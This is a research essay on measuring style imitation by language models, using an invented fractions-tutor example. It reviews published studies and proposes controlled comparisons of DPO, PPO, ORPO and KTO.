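An imitation can copy some of an author's markers without failing, because markers help to identify authors. Gupta and Ishihara used shared three-word sequences to measure how closely each Amazon reviewer's sentences resembled those in the same person's other reviews. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the closest pair averaged 0.33. GPT 5.2's closest match to the samples averaged only about 0.15, while Gemini 3 Pro's was above 0.9. The human comparison covered more text, so the gap between people and GPT 5.2 may be somewhat overstated. Even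 so, an imitation can reuse too little of an author's phrasing as well as too much.

A brand voice may require only surface markers. Suppose an airline asks for short sentences, British spelling, no exclamation marks and the same sign-off in every message. Customers and managers can check all of these in the text. A model that follows these rules has learned the style, whether or not it has any deeper grasp of the airline's character.

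*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), an early study of imitation, shows both the value and the limits of markers. The researchers fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT, then checked how often the models' replies shared features with ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt, which gives a realistic ceiling.

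| Feature | Before training | After training | A second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list when ChatGPT's reply does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's reply does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But after imitation training, accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 17% to 10% for a model with seven billion parameters, and from 20% to 15% for one with 13 billion. ChatGPT scored 31%. One imitation reply about reinforcement learning had the same overview, list of differences and closing summary as ChatGPT's, but its explanation was completely wrong.

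The models successfully imitated ChatGPT's style. This also taught them to decline questionable requests, as ChatGPT did, and made their replies less toxic. But crowdworkers mistook their confident style for a sign of knowledge.

Much of a tutor's style depends on judging the student's work. "Nearly!" suits an answer that is nearly right, so a model could use it as often as the tutor does and still apply it to answers that are far off. Deciding when to withhold the answer is even harder. A tutor may ask a question after a first mistake and explain after a third, so a model that always asks has learned only part of the habit. SocraticLM's generic questions had this fault.

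The argument that markers are style therefore holds when simple rules determine where the markers go, but not when using them properly depends on a judgement the model has not learned to make. It also fails when the marker belongs to the wrong person, as the copied misspellings in the ASTRAPOP example probably did.

Krishna and colleagues note that some linguists consider style and meaning inseparable. The tutor's decision to ask what 2 and 3 both go into supports this view, since it affects both the manner and the content of the reply. A test of teaching voice has to include such decisions even if a stricter definition of style would leave them out.

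### Five tests on the fractions tutor

The two invented replies to the fractions student make the tests easier to compare. Reply A opens with the tutor's "Nearly!" but gives away the answer, 5/6, while reply B guides the student with a question but doesn't use the tutor's wording. In the table, each reply is assumed to be typical of the model that wrote it.

| Test | Model behind reply A | Model behind reply B |
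|---|---|---|
| New topics | Still opens like the tutor and gives the answer away | Still asks a question in somebody else's words |
| Known markers removed | Loses much of its resemblance | Hardly changes |
| Labels for teaching moves | Fails | Passes |
| A metric never used in training | Does well if the metric measures wording | Does well if the metric measures moves |
| Blind readers who know the tutor | Sounds right but gives too much help | Helps in the right way but sounds wrong |

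### New topics

A developer could train both models on fractions and test them on geometry. A model that had memorised pieces of the tutor's messages might ask about 2 and 3 in a problem about triangles. The model behind reply A might instead write "Nearly! The angles add up to 180", which would show that both the opening and the habit of giving answers away carry over to new subjects.

A test for learned style needs a control in which the model sees none of the author's writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models a summary of a real text by one of 400 everyday authors and asked them to write a text from it in that author's style. The prompt included either five samples of the author's writing or none. A classifier then judged whether the result and the real text had the same author. Such classifiers were 88% to 91% accurate on pairs of human texts.

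| Kind of writing | Accepted as the author's, with five samples | Accepted as the author's, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Emails | 96.4% | 86.0% |
| Reddit posts | 65.9% | 53.3% |
| Blogs | 21.3% | 10.4% |

These figures are for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models. The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because the model did almost as well without samples of the journalist's writing. The summary gave it the right content, and perhaps any competent news article on the same subject would have passed. Adding the samples raised scores by 3.5 percentage points for news and by 10 to 13 for the other kinds of writing. A comparison of DPO and PPO should report the same kind of gain over a model given the topic but no samples of the author's writing.

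### Removing the markers

For the next test, the researcher lists the tutor's known markers, such as "Nearly!", favourite phrases, emoji and missing full stops. The researcher then removes or standardises them in the tutor's texts and the models' replies, and recalculates the style scores. Without "Nearly!", reply A resembles the tutor's mainly in a phrase that comes partly from the problem. The text of reply B stays the same because it contains none of the markers.

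If DPO's lead over PPO disappears once the listed markers are controlled for, those markers were responsible for it. If the lead remains, DPO may have learned something deeper about the style, or just markers that nobody listed.

The reverse test is just as useful and takes one line of code. The researcher adds "Nearly!" to the start of every reply from a generic model and measures how much its score rises. If the score rises as much as it did after DPO, it provides no evidence that DPO taught the model anything beyond adding that word. This gives a baseline that a real method should beat, like the random sentences Krishna and colleagues used.

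Copying and changes in length need separate checks. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) found that asking a model to imitate a sample produced high style scores, but they attributed those scores to copying and set them aside because the outputs shared a lot of wording with the sample. On short texts, TinyStyler's outputs were 2.3 to 4.4 times as long as the source, which gave the style embeddings more material to match. A comparison should therefore report length and overlap with the author's samples beside every style score, and judge both against the author's own habits.

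### Labelling the moves

Trained coders or a tested classifier can label each reply by its teaching move. On this measure, only reply B matches the tutor, and reply A gets no credit for "Nearly!"

A model can make the right moves at the wrong times, so counting moves is not enough. Suppose the tutor asks a question in 60% of replies and explains in the rest. A model that chose at random in the same proportions would match the overall counts on average, but it would agree with the tutor's choice only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Researchers should compare moves within each kind of situation, such as a first mistake, a repeated mistake or a request for the answer. They should also ask the tutor to answer some of the same messages again weeks later. If the tutor repeats the earlier move only 75% of the time, no model can reasonably be expected to agree with the tutor much more often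 than that.

### Using a different metric

A metric that played no part in training or selection gives a fairer result, as a comparison by Tran and colleagues suggests. TinyStyler beat their system on the Wegmann embedding but had no consistent lead on LUAR or StyleDistance. TinyStyler's developers had used embeddings trained in a similar way to Wegmann's, both to guide its output and to choose its training examples. Human annotators and GPT-4.1 both preferred Tran and colleagues' system.

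A new metric can still reward the same markers as the old one, so it should also work differently. Wang, Tripto and colleagues found that the classifier accepted only 19% of blog imitations as the author's. A second measure, based on word categories, grammar and punctuation, matched 83% of the imitations to the right author, about as high as its rate for the authors' real blogs. The second measure alone would have suggested that the models imitated bloggers almost perfectly.

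*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports a milder conflict, in which two evaluations only partly agreed on which language model best imitated Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. One used short sequences of text and mostly captured surface features, while the other used embeddings and captured a broader profile. For the fractions tutor, separate metrics should measure wording and moves, and researchers should not average them into a single score, because replies A and B could then tie.

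### Readers and how well they know the author

The largest reader study here shows how much the choice of readers matters. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and creative-writing graduate students imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers compared an AI excerpt and a student excerpt with a real one by the author and chose the closer imitation, without knowing who had written which. The readers were 28 of the graduate students, who never judged their own work, and 516 other people with college degrees.

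| AI method | Expert readers choosing the AI imitation | General readers choosing the AI imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 sample excerpts | About 29% | About 51% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's complete works | 74% | 80% |

(The figures for prompting follow from the published odds ratios of 0.16 and 1.06. After fine-tuning, the odds ratios were 8.16 and 16.65, which sound more dramatic than the win rates because they divide the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human.)

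Experts saw a large fault in the prompted imitations that general readers either missed or did not mind. Experts also agreed with one another much more than general readers did, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.10. If only general readers had judged the contest, they might have missed most of what fine-tuning improved.

After fine-tuning, readers preferred the AI imitation for 29 of 30 authors, so the result does not depend on a few easy cases, though it rests on only one fine-tuned excerpt per author. The excerpts shared little wording with the real ones (ROUGE-L scores of 0.16 to 0.23), so direct copying is unlikely to explain the preference. Fine-tuning improved the imitations partly by removing general habits of AI writing. A detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés explained part of the experts' dislike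 of the prompted excerpts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared AI imitations with imitations by trained human writers. Lit Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan* describes graduate students as preferring AI imitations "to the writers themselves", but the published experiment did not test this. It used only supervised fine-tuning, with no DPO or PPO stage, so any preference method now has to improve on fine-tuning that already beats trained human imitators.

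Readers shown one real excerpt can compare wording, but they can't learn from it when the author would make a particular choice. Readers who know the author's work can judge that too. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered ten questions and GPT-3 wrote four alternative answers to each. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked the real answer 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20% expected from guessing. The experts were still wrong about half the time, even though GPT-3 is very old by current standards.

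Authors can be too generous when judging whether a text matches their own style. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) describes a study in which people edited AI drafts and felt that the results sounded like them, while LUAR still detected traces of the model. LUAR could be wrong, but people may also accept a text as their own because they agree with it or have worked on it.

Colleagues and former pupils would be suitable readers for the fractions tutor. They should answer two questions separately: which reply sounds more like the tutor, and which gives the kind of help the tutor would give. They would probably choose reply A for the first and reply B for the second. Some pairs should contain the tutor's real reply and a generic chatbot's. If readers cannot tell which is the tutor's, their judgement of DPO and PPO should be given little weight.

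### A fair contest between DPO, ORPO, KTO and PPO

A fair comparison would give every method the same base model, the same texts by each author and the same preference pairs. The chosen reply in each pair would be the author's real one. The rejected replies would vary the wording and the move separately, as in the adaptation of Zhu's method for the fractions tutor.

| Method | Starting point | Use of the pairs |
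|---|---|---|
| DPO | The shared SFT model | Trains on them directly |
| KTO | The shared SFT model | Splits each pair into one good and one bad reply |
| PPO | The shared SFT model | Trains a reward model on them, then samples replies to the same prompts |
| ORPO | The base model in one run, the SFT model in another | Trains on them directly |

ORPO needs two runs, one from the SFT model and one from the base model, because its loss already includes SFT. The first run gives it an extra round of imitation, while the second leaves out the separate SFT stage that the other methods had. The comparison should also include the SFT model without any preference training. Adding iterative DPO with PPO's reward model would help to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of online sampling.

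Each method should get the same tuning effort, unlike in the ASTRAPOP experiments. This could mean the same number of settings or the same computing time, and the choice matters because a PPO run takes much longer than a DPO run. Trying twenty settings for each method would be fair to PPO, and researchers could also report which method was ahead after a fixed number of hours. They should choose the settings on a validation set, with a metric they will not use for the final result.

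Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much scores vary by chance. Suppose a method's style score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. With five seeds per method, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 0.03, so chance could easily explain DPO's lead of 0.012 over PPO on Reddit users.

Researchers should also compare the trained models at the same distance from the reference model. If DPO scores 0.55 with a KL divergence of 30 and PPO scores 0.50 with a divergence of 10, DPO may be better at imitation or may only have moved further. Researchers can train models with each method at several strengths, measure every model's divergence from the shared SFT model on the same new prompts, and compare scores at equal divergence. Using the same β would not be enough, because β has different effects in DPO, KTO and PPO, and ORPO does not use it.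 Longer replies accumulate more divergence, so researchers should report divergence per token as well. They should also report each method's best score at any divergence, because imitating an unusual author may require a large change.

The final evaluation should not use any judge that had a role in training or tuning. This excludes PPO's reward model and any language model that wrote the training replies. The evaluation would combine move labels, a style metric of a different kind from the one used for tuning, a check for copied text, and readers who know the authors' work but aren't told where each text came from. Researchers should name the main measure in advance, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did by preregistering their study, and resample whole authors to calculate margins of error.

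With 20 authors, four methods and five seeds, such a contest would need 400 trained models, not counting tuning runs and additional entries. Training one model for all the authors, with samples of the target author's writing in the prompt, would reduce this to 20. This smaller contest would test how well each method teaches a model to imitate from samples, and the winner may not be the method that works best when each author has a separate model.
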